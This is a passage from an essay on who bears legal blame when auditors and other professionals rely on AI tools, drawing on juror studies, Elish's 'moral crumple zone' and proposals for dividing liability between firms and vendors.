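More recent studies that compare AI with people doing the same work often find that using AI counts against the auditor. Olvera, Kipp and colleagues (2020), in *Audit Data Analytics and Jurors' Assessment of Auditor Negligence*, found that jurors judged auditors more negligent when AI rather than the audit team chose which unusual items to follow up. Jurors were harshest when no professional standard covered the technology. *The Effects of the Use of Artificial Intelligence and Task Complexity* reports that jurors more often found negligence when AI performed a procedure, especially a complex one. *When Does Reliance on Technology Elevate Auditor Liability?* finds an effect only for subjective tasks in which managers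 had committed fraud.

These results are compatible with the older ones. A juror can dislike an audit firm's decision to give work to a machine and still blame an auditor who ignored a reliable machine's warning. For an auditor who already has a tool, the responses of both the judges and the jurors in these experiments make overriding it riskier than following it.

*The effects of control risk and litigation risk on decision aid reliance* (Gomaa, Hunton and Rose, 2008) found that 118 audit practitioners relied more on a decision aid when the risk of a lawsuit was high. *Auditors decision aids*, an earlier account of the research, reports that auditors tended to defer to the aid's unrealistic recommendation when the client's controls were weak and a lawsuit was likely. Those who relied on the aid most believed it would help them defend themselves in court. The threat of liability can therefore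 lead professionals to agree with a tool, although it is meant to make them careful.

### The moral crumple zone

The anthropologist Madeleine Elish has a name for the person who takes the blame in such arrangements. The crumple zone of a car absorbs the force of a crash to protect the people inside. In *Moral Crumple Zones* (2019), she argues that the human in a highly automated system can absorb the blame for a failure, which protects the technology and the organisations behind it. Her argument runs roughly as follows:

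1. Designers, managers and operators share control of an automated system.
2. The operator often has little real control and poor information, but is closest to the accident.
3. The public and the courts are used to looking for one person's mistake.
4. Blame therefore falls on the operator out of proportion to his or her control, and the people who designed the system have less reason to change it.

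One of her examples is the accident at the Three Mile Island nuclear plant in 1979. A light on the control panel went out when the system sent the signal to close a valve, whether or not the valve had closed. The operators thought the valve was shut while coolant kept escaping, and much of the early blame went to them. A more recent case is the self-driving Uber test car that killed a pedestrian in Arizona in 2018. Prosecutors found no basis for charging the company. The safety driver, who according to police had been streaming a television programme, later pleaded guilty to endangerment. She bore some of the blame, but people are bad at monitoring a machine that seldom requires them to act, and that was her job.

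Elish's argument applies to auditing only in part. The engagement partner has considerable control and can demand more testing, refuse to use a tool or decline to sign. The fines also fall mainly on the firm. In the Made.com case, EY paid about 24 times as much as its partner. The argument applies better to a junior who has two minutes for each date, or to a partner whose firm's central team chose the tool, set its threshold and ran its tests. Neither could have found out that the tool performed worse on this client's contracts.

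Defenders of undivided responsibility reply that if the firm, the vendor and the model's developer each bore a share, each could blame the others, and an injured company might have to sue all three. A firm that has to pay for every negligent error also has good reason to test its tools, train its staff and bargain with vendors. This is a strong argument for making the firm liable to the injured company, but it does not show that the firm, or an individual reviewer, should ultimately bear the whole cost.

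Whether liability leads to better tools depends partly on whether the firm can tell a good tool from a bad one. Suppose a vendor could spend £5,000 per audit to reduce the chance of a £2 million error from 2 per cent to 1 per cent. The improvement would save £20,000 per audit on average. If the contract caps the vendor's liability at £50,000, the vendor would save only £500 of that, so liability gives it no reason to spend the £5,000. A firm that bore the rest of the loss would pay £5,000 more for the better tool, but it would need evidence that the tool was better.

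Professionals disagree about how to divide liability. *Radiologist burnout* cites a European survey in which 41 per cent of respondents expected radiologists to take legal responsibility for bad outcomes from AI, and another 41 per cent favoured sharing it with the manufacturer.

The European Commission proposed an AI Liability Directive in 2022 that would have made it easier to obtain evidence from providers and to prove causation, but it later withdrew the proposal. The directive would have done little for people who sign off AI suggestions. Its preamble set aside cases in which an AI system only gave advice and a person then decided what to do, because the harm could be traced to that person. Elish, by contrast, sees these as the cases in which the wrong person is most likely to be blamed.

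The legal scholars Nicholson Price and Glenn Cohen make a more promising proposal for hospitals in *Locating Liability for Medical AI* (2024). They argue that the hospital should be broadly liable for negligent care involving AI, because a tool's performance varies between hospitals and each hospital is well placed to monitor it. Liability should shift to the developer if it withholds the information the hospital needs for monitoring. In an audit version, the firm would be liable for any tool that performs worse on real audits than in certification, unless the vendor had changed the model without notice or refused to share its error rates. Firms could write much of this into their vendor contracts now, if they have enough bargaining power.
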